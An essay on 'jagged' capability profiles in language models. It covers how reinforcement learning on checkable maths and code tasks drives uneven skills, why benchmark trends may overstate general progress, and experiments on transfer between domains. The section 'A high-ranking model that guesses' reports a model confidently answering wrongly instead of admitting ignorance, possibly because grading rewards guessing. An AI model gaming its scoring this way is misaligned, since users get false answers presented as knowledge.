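# Spiky capability profiles from targeted post-training and what they mean for forecasts

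## How targeted training produces spiky capability profiles

Large language models have spiky capability profiles, meaning that they are much stronger in some domains than in others. Many writers call this unevenness "jaggedness". It comes partly from how developers train the models. They train hardest in domains where a computer can check the answers, mainly mathematics and code, and benchmarks also measure these domains most often. A rising benchmark score can therefore overstate general progress, which matters for forecasts and safety rules based on such scores.

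### From predicting text to solving problems

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It receives a passage from a huge collection of mostly human writing and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes this as imitation learning because it pushes the model towards patterns people have already written down.

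Post-training covers everything after that. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good answers, then turn to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying sample text, and each attempt's score determines whether similar attempts become more or less likely.

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods differ in how they score answers. Some use a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences, to score answers that no program can check, such as a letter of condolence. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs tests on code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described RLVR as the major new stage that developers added in 2025.

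A single RLVR step on a maths problem looks like this. Take the question of what remainder 7^100 leaves on division by 5. (The answer is 1. Powers of 7 leave the remainders 2, 4, 3, 1 over and over, and the hundredth power falls at the end of a cycle.) The developer has the model answer eight times, with some randomness, so that the eight chains of reasoning differ. Suppose three of them end in 1 and five end in something else. The checker looks only at the final answer, and gives one point to each of the three and nothing to the rest. In a common version of the method, the training procedure next subtracts the group's average score, 3/8 or 0.375. Each correct attempt then carries a weight of +0.625 and each wrong one a weight of −0.375, and the model changes in proportion to those weights:

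change in the model ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the i-th attempt, rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score. The last term, ∇ log p(yᵢ), is the direction to change the model's internal numbers to make that attempt more probable. The update therefore makes the three good chains of reasoning a little more likely and the five bad ones a little less likely. Training repeats this process on a very large number of problems.

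If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model can already solve some of the time. An attempt that got the cycle wrong but guessed the correct answer, 1, gets the same +0.625 weight as a sound derivation.

A reward model would instead have scored each of the eight attempts on how much people would probably like it, whether or not anyone knew the right remainder. That makes it usable on the letter of condolence. But because its score is a prediction of human taste, a fluent wrong answer may get a high score.

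### Why developers aim at maths and code

Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, lists several reasons for the choice. Step-by-step thinking helps in both fields, and many people consider them very hard, so success in them is impressive. Code is also a lucrative product, and AI companies are full of people who know how to write it and can tell when a model has written it badly.

Her main reason, though, is that software can grade the work cheaply. A program can check the numbers in a calculation, a proof checker can validate a formal proof, and a test suite can show whether code works or how fast it runs. If people had to grade every attempt, the model would get only as many attempts as the developer could pay graders for, and harder tasks would need scarcer, more expensive graders. Waiting for them would also take time, which is scarcer than money for AI companies. With automatic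 grading, computing power becomes the main limit on how long training can continue, and the companies have been buying a great deal of it.

RL suits tasks whose results are easy to check, and these are not always tasks with a single right answer. Toner gives two examples. Whether a reaction pathway will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it out takes a laboratory. A poem that must obey a list of formal constraints has no single correct version, but checking the constraints is easy. The poem therefore suits this kind of training better than the chemistry, even though hardly anyone would pay for it.

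Developers are trying to widen the set of gradable tasks. One approach is to have a language model judge the answers, which works for almost any subject, but the model's verdicts may not reflect what the developer cares about. Toner says whether they do has to be tested task by task. In a later talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner named business strategy, event planning and arranging a child's summer camps as tasks that still lack a good reward signal, though none is among the most intellectually demanding things people do.

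There is also reason to expect these spikes to rise above human level. Imitating human text tends to bring a model towards human-level work, but RL against an automatic checker has no such stopping point. Toner cites AlphaZero as a precedent, which learned Go by playing against itself and far surpassed the best human players.

### Where the word "jagged" came from

The word "jagged" was in use before the boom in RLVR. It comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the main results.

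On a product innovation exercise, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. In the other exercise, a brand strategy case, the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints buried in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the hint in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

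The researchers used the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between tasks GPT-4 could and could not do. It separated tasks that looked about equally hard to the people doing them. One failed case proves that such a boundary exists but gives little information about its shape.

Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, has kept using the term, including in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Toner credits Karpathy with popularising it further. Karpathy also linked the pattern to a cause, writing in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December, that models spike in capability near the domains where RLVR is possible.

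RLVR can't be the only cause of spikes. OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the "reasoning models" that rely on RLVR, in September 2024, but the GPT-4 that the consultants used was already jagged a year earlier.

### Where the spikes come from

Pretraining data alone can produce a spiky profile. Bhatia (2026) demonstrated this with a toy example in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, training a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model learned only by imitating a solving algorithm, without reinforcement learning. It solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards that were not in its training data, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it reproduced the algorithm's exact moves.

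Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from completion. It played a few wrong moves, assigning the first ones a probability of over 97%, and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million random starting boards used in training most likely included none. A tiny model of one game is very different from a commercial system, but the experiment isolates the mechanism well. The model was strong on the kinds of boards that were common in its training data but failed on rare ones that a child would find easiest.

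RL targeting builds on the capability profile left by pretraining. Karpathy states the link between this targeting and capability spikes as fact. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) say more cautiously that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may increase jaggedness by optimizing a model for specific goals. They present this as something for developers to measure, and they propose formal measures of jaggedness.

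Targeted training can also flatten a profile. Mollick points out that language models were notoriously weak at mathematics until that became an obvious obstacle and developers worked on it. Training on a weak domain first brings it level with the others, and produces a peak only if the developer keeps going. How far that peak rises above other domains then depends on transfer, the share of a gain in a targeted domain that also appears in domains the developer did not train on.

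Some of the spikiness also comes from the standard of comparison. People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness by how much a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human one. Under their definition, a model with the same peaks and valleys as people would count as smooth. They trace the observation back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation while basic perception took a lot. Even a developer who trained equally hard on every domain would probably end up with a model that looked lopsided to us.

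Some unevenness also comes from the setting a model works in. Toner compares a code base, which is text that can go straight into a model's input, with a colleague's job managing research grants, which involves several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to call for an exception. Mollick adds that, unlike employees, language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. More training on mathematics is unlikely to fix either problem.

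### A high-ranking model that guesses

A model can have a high overall score and still do badly on a particular behaviour. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra also came second in factual knowledge and first on a test of scientific research workflows, but at its maximum effort setting it had a "hallucination rate" of 59%.

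Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines that rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. Astra therefore gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not 59% of all questions. In those cases, it could have admitted that it did not know.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in October. Argon answered fewer questions correctly, about 48%. Out of 100 questions, it would get roughly 48 right and 2 wrong, and it would decline or give a partial answer on the other 50. It also stood nine points below the index's leader at the time. The 4% depends somewhat on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had put the figure at 15% in September, before the company removed questions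 that had become too easy. OpenAI's previous Astra model scored about 50% on both versions, so the gap between the two developers remains.

One possible explanation is the way developers grade answers. In the remainder problem, "I don't know" would have earned zero points, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess would sometimes have earned one. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same point about benchmarks, arguing that if wrong answers carry no penalty, models and the companies that train them have an incentive to attempt every question. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether this happened with Astra. Developers can penalise wrong guesses, and the rate reflects a model's tendency to guess as much as its ability.

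Coding did not lead the gains in GPT-6.2 Astra. Compared with its predecessor, the model gained five points on the Intelligence Index and none on the company's index of coding agents, while its guessing rate rose by nine points. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in everyday use, in which the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's verdict, though he says most of the feedback on the model has been negative.

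### Trends and thresholds

When a model's capability profile is spiky, forecasters can't measure a few abilities and extrapolate the rest. One question this raises is whether trends in test scores overstate general progress when developers train and test in the same domains. The answer depends largely on how many other domains developers can learn to grade automatically and how much gains in graded domains carry over to the rest, two factors that Toner singled out.

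Spiky profiles may also make capability thresholds less reliable. These are levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Morris and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks look for spikes in dangerous domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a complex attack usually needs several skills. A model could therefore trigger safeguards too early if it excels at the tested skill but lacks the others an attack requires, or too late if the test happens to probe one of its weak spots. A dangerous spike could also trigger no safeguards if it appears in a domain that has no threshold.

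## Why benchmark trends might overstate general progress

Suppose a forecaster uses the yearly rise in an index of benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI is improving at a wider body of work, such as all office work. If targeted training makes the index rise faster than AI improves at that work, the forecaster will overestimate progress. A small model can show how the size of this error depends on a few quantities.

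### A small model

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. Every domain improves by g points a year through better pretraining and other general advances. Reinforcement learning adds another r points a year in the domains developers target and t × r points in the others, where t is the degree of transfer, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Targeted domains make up a share w of the benchmarks and a share v of the work the forecaster cares about.

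The index then grows by g + r[w + (1 − w)t] a year, and the work by g + r[v + (1 − v)t]. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

overstatement = (w − v)(1 − t)r

If general progress adds 5 points a year in every domain, and targeted post-training adds another 10 in targeted domains and 3 elsewhere, then targeted domains gain 15 points a year and the others gain 8. If targeted domains make up 80% of a benchmark index but only 20% of the work being forecast, the index gains 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 8 = 13.6 points a year, while performance on the work gains 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4. A forecaster who treats the index as a measure of the work will overestimate progress by 4.2 points a year, or 12.6 points after three years.

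General progress, g, cancels out of the formula because it raises performance on the benchmarks and on the work equally. The gap is zero if everything transfers (t = 1) or if the benchmarks and the work contain the same share of targeted domains (w = v). It can also be negative.

| Case | Index growth | Work growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 13.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| No transfer (t = 0) | 13.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
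| High transfer (t = 0.8) | 14.6 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Developers target more of the work (v = 0.6) | 13.6 | 12.2 | 1.4 |
| Developers target all of the work (v = 1) | 13.6 | 15.0 | −1.4 |

The last row could describe a forecast about programming alone. The index understates progress in programming because a fifth of the index measures domains that developers neglect. Whether a trend overstates progress therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

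In the model, the index also exaggerates turning points. Before developers begin reinforcement learning, r is zero and the lines for the index and the work both rise by 5 points a year. Afterwards, the annual rise increases by 8.6 points for the index and 4.4 for the work, so the real acceleration looks about twice as large on the index.

### Why benchmarks lean towards targeted domains

w is likely to exceed v because benchmarks and RLVR both need a way to score answers. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy argued that almost any benchmark is therefore open to RLVR, and that teams inevitably build training tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

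Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar habit in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that developers pretrain on all the data they can get but have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning, and that researchers who want good scores on release day take ideas from the tests. Sutskever thought this happened inadvertently and offered it as a possible explanation of why models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. If he is right, w would be high even if benchmark writers had picked their subjects neutrally.

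Sutskever also suspected transfer was low. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100 hours. Most people would bet on the second to have the better career, and he thought models resembled the first.

Benchmarks can mislead even within a single domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, with pylons for what it knows and planks that sag in between. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer averages them and gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, they will wrongly decide to cross if they rely on the engineer's figure.

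Doubling the pylons everywhere cuts the spans from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4, which halves both the engineer's average and the walker's. Targeted training is more like adding a pylon in the middle of each short span and leaving the long ones alone, which gives spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres. The engineer's average falls by a third, to 3.3 metres, but the walker's falls only from 6.8 to 6.6. The engineer's average is biased because it gives every span equal weight, whatever its length. A benchmark sampled from the tasks people bring to a model would avoid this bias.

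### Average skill and weakest skill

So far, the model has represented work as a weighted average, in which strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. But some jobs require every skill, and the weakest one limits performance. In the model, performance on such a job eventually improves at the rate of the slowest-improving skill, 8 points a year, compared with 13.6 for the index. If a targeted skill starts out as the weakest, performance at first improves by 15 points a year, until a neglected skill becomes the limit.

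Economists call an extreme version of this "O-ring production", after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. A process with ten steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds about 90% of the time. If one step drops to 50%, the success rate falls to about 46%, and perfecting the other nine would raise it only to 50%.

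A person can often take over a step the model does badly, though, so weak steps limit a model most when it works alone. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies O-ring production to automation and adds a cost for handing work back and forth between people and models. The gains from automation therefore depend on both the number of automatable tasks and their position in the workflow.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats average and weakest skill as two ends of one scale. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) For scores s₁ to sₙ in n domains, the generalised mean is:

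Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Fourati applied this formula to another research team's scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ordinary average rose from 27% to 58%. A balance-sensitive score, which averages the results for p between −1 and 1, rose from 7% to 24%.

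GPT-5's score was low mainly because it got a zero for storing long-term memories. When p is zero or below, a single zero would make the overall score zero, so Fourati substituted a tiny positive number, and the 24% depends partly on that choice. The comparison is also ambiguous about progress, because the balance-sensitive score rose by fewer points than the average (17 against 31) but more than tripled while the average roughly doubled.

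Weak skills can also make progress abrupt. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 in which only the memory score changed, rising from 0% to 30%. This adds three points to the ordinary average but far more to the balance-sensitive score. A forecaster who tracked only the weakest skill would have seen almost no progress until a developer fixed that weakness.

### Can developers train in every skill?

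Much of the disagreement over forecasts is about whether t is low and will stay low. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took developers' behaviour as evidence that it is. They were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people do not rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

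Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objected that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. If most jobs consist of such tasks, v stays small no matter how many environments developers build.

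Patel anticipated the objection that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company. His argument is weaker where he considers only two extremes, a model that learns almost anything by itself and one that learns only what developers put in. With transfer of 0.3, for example, practice environments are worth building, and each one also helps a little on other tasks. Spending on these environments is evidence that developers do not expect full transfer, but they may still expect a good deal of it.

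Some commentators go further than Patel and hold that only pretraining gives general ability. On this view, RLVR raises a model's skill only on the tasks developers train it on, and on anything new the model performs at the lower level it reached through pretraining. This corresponds to the no-transfer row of the table, where the gap is 6 points a year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the opposite view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He compared reinforcement learning to the early history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by inferring a rough relationship between them. Amodei expected similar generalisation as reinforcement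 learning spread from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said the aim was to get the model to generalise, not to teach it every possible skill.

This reply combines two claims that are separate in the model. The first is that developers will target more of the work, which raises v. Raising v from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the gap from 4.2 points to 1.4. The second is that training on more domains raises t. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.8 instead cuts the gap from 4.2 points to 1.2. Only the second claim addresses the macrophage problem, because tasks too small to target can improve only through transfer. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the second claim some support, reporting substantially better generalisation after training in several environments.

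In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accepted that narrow reinforcement learning generalises poorly, but expected training across thousands of environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks. They estimated that for reinforcement learning to use as much computing power as pretraining did, developers would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years to complete. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each.

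They proposed building tasks from existing software, which a model would have to reproduce exactly from a specification. These tasks would vary widely within programming, but programming is already a targeted domain, and they doubted that training on them would make models competent at management. Their company, Mechanize, builds such training environments, so it had a commercial interest in the forecast, as Amodei did in his.

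Amodei said that Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He was nearly certain that models would master both kinds. His remaining doubt was about tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. If he was wrong, he expected models to do all of the checkable tasks but only some of the others.

In December 2025, Patel called it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. But in November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said this would take most of a decade. Progress in domains where answers can be checked had persuaded him that AI would soon match the best human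 AI researchers, and that copies of this AI could then speed up everything else.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that missing learning abilities make current models less productive. The two positions are compatible in the small model. AI research involves a lot of code and measurable results, so v is high for it even if v is low for office work in general. If automated researchers then find better training methods, g and t could rise for all work, and a large gap today would be a poor guide to the gap a few years later.

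In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train other models. He thinks this will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the resulting models very different in kind.

### What a point on the scale means

All of these calculations assume that a point represents the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same step at any temperature, but test scores only rank models and don't measure how far apart they are. Similarly, if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, it is reasonable to think the first is better at maths, but absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

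Two popular charts of AI progress illustrate the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, rises in a fairly straight line. The evaluation organisation METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. That chart curves steeply upwards. Lewis shows that the time horizon roughly doubles for every six percentage points that a model gains on METR's tasks, so the two charts show nearly the same trend on different scales.

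Neither time horizon nor Epoch's index is clearly the right scale for ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Epoch's index avoids this result, but its units come from an assumed curve relating ability to benchmark score. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The index also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, it could only show the order of the models, not how far apart they are.

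Lewis's other argument, which bears more directly on targeted training, is that people design and choose benchmarks on which current models score differently, so the benchmarks change along with the models. Growth in both charts speeds up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. In the small model, raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the index's growth from 11.5 to 13.6 points a year even though the AI models improve no faster.

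The time horizon may have a similar flaw. METR's shortest tasks are single software actions, while its longer ones need many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Scores therefore climb faster once models reach the longer tasks, and the 2024 acceleration begins at about that point. The two indices may agree because they share this artefact, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation.

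Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks in Epoch's index separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, did not show the acceleration. But a real acceleration could produce the same pattern if the index adjusts correctly for its sharper tests. Lewis did not recalculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, because so little data would remain that even a real change in trend might disappear.

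Despite this criticism, the index is still useful for ranking models and for comparing very large gaps with very small ones. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, and in the discussion under *General capability* Lewis agreed that this partly validates the idea of a more capable model. But a figure such as 4.2 points a year has no fixed meaning. To test whether the index overstates progress, a forecaster has to use it to predict something with its own unit, such as the share of real tasks that models finish or the number of cyberattacks, and then check whether the prediction comes true.

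Lewis considers economic measures the least bad general summary of progress, because people already know why they care about unemployment or what a customer will pay for a better model. However, these measures give little early warning, and they were inconsistent in August 2026, when AI companies' revenue and investment were growing roughly exponentially but any effect on employment was hard to find.

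## Experiments on whether training in one domain carries over to others

Developers rarely disclose everything they train commercial models on, so outsiders cannot measure transfer in them directly. Researchers instead experiment on open models, which anyone can download and train further. They test a model in several domains, train it in one of them and test it again. If training on maths raises its maths score by 10 points and its law score by 3, transfer from maths to law is 0.3.

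The published results imply values from below zero to well above one. Much of the spread comes from whether the model could already work through a problem and lay out an answer before the experiment. Models that couldn't had to learn this first, which raises scores on almost any test.

### Maths, code and professional knowledge

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the models they started from. The developers of all 18 had used reinforcement learning and disclosed the training data, so the team could sort 16 benchmarks by whether each model had trained in that domain. The benchmarks covered maths, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects, mainly medicine, law and finance. On average, the trained models scored 2.87 points higher than the original models in domains they had trained in and 3.19 points lower in other domains.

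These averages depend heavily on two of the 18 models, both coding models from the Absolute Zero family, which had the largest gains in their trained domains. Eight others got worse even in the domains they had trained in. One of the Absolute Zero models solved 77% of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, while its starting point, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 0.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B specialises in programming, so it probably failed to present its answers in the expected form. Without the two Absolute Zero models, the average gain in trained domains becomes a loss of 0.2 points, and the average loss elsewhere grows to 3.7. The average change is still better in trained domains than elsewhere, but by 3.4 points instead of 6.1.

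The 18 pairs also differ in size, algorithm and amount of training. To remove those differences, the team trained three copies of the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and had already learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The team trained one copy on 40,000 maths problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and the third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

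| Benchmark | Before | Maths run | Code run | Knowledge run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programs) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
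| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Maths training helped with most of the code benchmarks. Code training more than doubled the BigCodeBench score but lowered HumanEval by 12 points and GSM8K by almost 5, so it did not clearly help with maths. Hu and colleagues report that maths and code help each other, but the evidence that code helps maths comes from the 18 pairs, where models trained only on code gained 15.44 points on maths, more than the 9.49 they gained on code. Much of that maths gain again comes from a single Absolute Zero model, which went from 11% to 80% on GSM8K.

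Outside maths and code, the maths run left the law score unchanged and lowered the finance score by 7 points. The knowledge run lowered the finance score by nearly 11 points and did worse than the starting model in its own domain overall, although its average reward rose by 71% during training. Since direct practice did not raise the overall score, the absence of a gain from maths practice is not very informative. The team's explanation is that law, medicine and finance have no common method, so practice in one does not help with the others. Another possibility is that a model this small lacks the facts, which a right-or-wrong signal cannot supply.

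In a longer maths run, the gap between maths and other domains grew with training. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.7 points in maths and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, or two passes through the data, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. The maths gain was also uneven across benchmarks. Halfway through, GSM8K had risen from 74.7% to 83.2%, while MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had fallen from 84.2% to 72.6%. The average still rose because it gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions.

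Training on a mix of domains, with 13,333 problems of each kind, raised scores by 1.9 points in code but still lowered them by 3.6 in maths and 2.2 in the knowledge subjects. The team had chosen the problems at random and expected a more careful mixture to do better.

### Learning from one's own answers or from another model's

The training method also affects transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that had improved at maths did not carry the gain over to other domains. Across model sizes and families, gains transferred more reliably in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

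The researchers then compared the two methods on one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same 47,000 maths problems. One version learned by RLVR, and the other learned to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the wrong ones removed. The average score over four maths benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with RLVR and to 49.8% with imitation.

Reinforcement learning raised the average on four other reasoning benchmarks, covering science, code, planning and healthcare exams, from 30.2% to 51.0%, while imitation raised it to 45.3%. The two methods differed much more on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following formatting instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the average on these tasks from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitation cut it to 21.1%.

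The team also measured how far each method had moved the model from the original. They asked both versions to write an email resigning from a job, with the title in double angle brackets. In the reinforcement-learning version's email, only 14 tokens ranked differently than they would have in the original model, and several of these were related to the request. The imitation version's email had 158 such tokens, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for checking a proof. Reinforcement learning changes the odds among answers the model already tends to write, while imitation also teaches it the habits of the model being imitated, whether or not they suit the task.

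The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to "on-policy" training, in which the model learns from its own outputs. Under this explanation, it matters little whether the training signal is a reward or a supervised target.

Training a model on its own outputs is probably not enough by itself for the learning to carry over to other domains. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five datasets in turn and tested each model on the domains it had not seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning transferred well. But when the models wrote their own answers and had to match a teacher's probabilities token by token, they were more likely to pick up the phrasing of the training domain and do worse in other domains.

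Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model by imitation, sometimes carries over to other domains. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that scores in other domains first fall and then recover as training continues, so an experiment that stops during the dip will underestimate transfer. Transfer also depends on the quality of the training solutions and the model's initial capability, so the heavy losses in Qwen3-14B may not be typical.

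A student model can pick up a teacher model's mathematical skill through answers about other subjects. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models wrote their own answers to questions, and a teacher model corrected them. Students that saw only code or science questions still improved at maths, and switching to a teacher from a different model lineage mattered more than changing the subject of the questions. When a teacher is used, a list of training questions would therefore be a poor guide to which domains the developer had targeted.

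### Checkable problems and open conversation

Patel and Amodei disagreed most about tasks that no program can grade. Experiments on such tasks are hard to interpret because researchers usually change the questions and the scoring together, training either on maths with an automatic checker or on conversation with a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They ran eight versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base, each with 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. The prompts were competition maths, web questions from many subjects, chat requests or a mixture.

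Training on maths prompts with a checker raised the HumanEval score from 58.5% to 82.9%, although almost none of the prompts involved programming. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 82.3%. More surprisingly, chat training also raised the average over four maths benchmarks from 38.4% to 45.7%, compared with 45.8% for maths training, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Maths training kept a small lead only on the hardest contest problems.

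Transfer in the other direction, from maths to chat, was weaker. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed rival, with a correction for length. The score rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after maths training with a checker, and to 61.2% after chat training with a reward model. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests, the score rose from 26.5% to 64.2% after maths training and to 79.4% after chat training. Maths training produced 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard.

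The gap comes from both the reward and the prompts. Replacing the checker with a reward model on the same maths prompts raised the AlpacaEval score only to 34.3%, presumably because good answers to a maths problem differ little except in whether they are right. On the web questions, the same change raised the score from 35.1% to 47.8%. Adding more checkable questions did not help. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 230,000 web questions with a checker, scored 30.3%. These results suggest that wider RLVR alone may not produce good conversation, at least at this scale.

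But a developer can improve both maths and chat in the same model. When half the prompts were maths and half were chat, and a reward model scored both, the trained model kept its maths gains and reached 54.0% on AlpacaEval. Training on maths first and then chat gave 83.2% on MATH-500, the highest score of any 4-billion-parameter version, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard.

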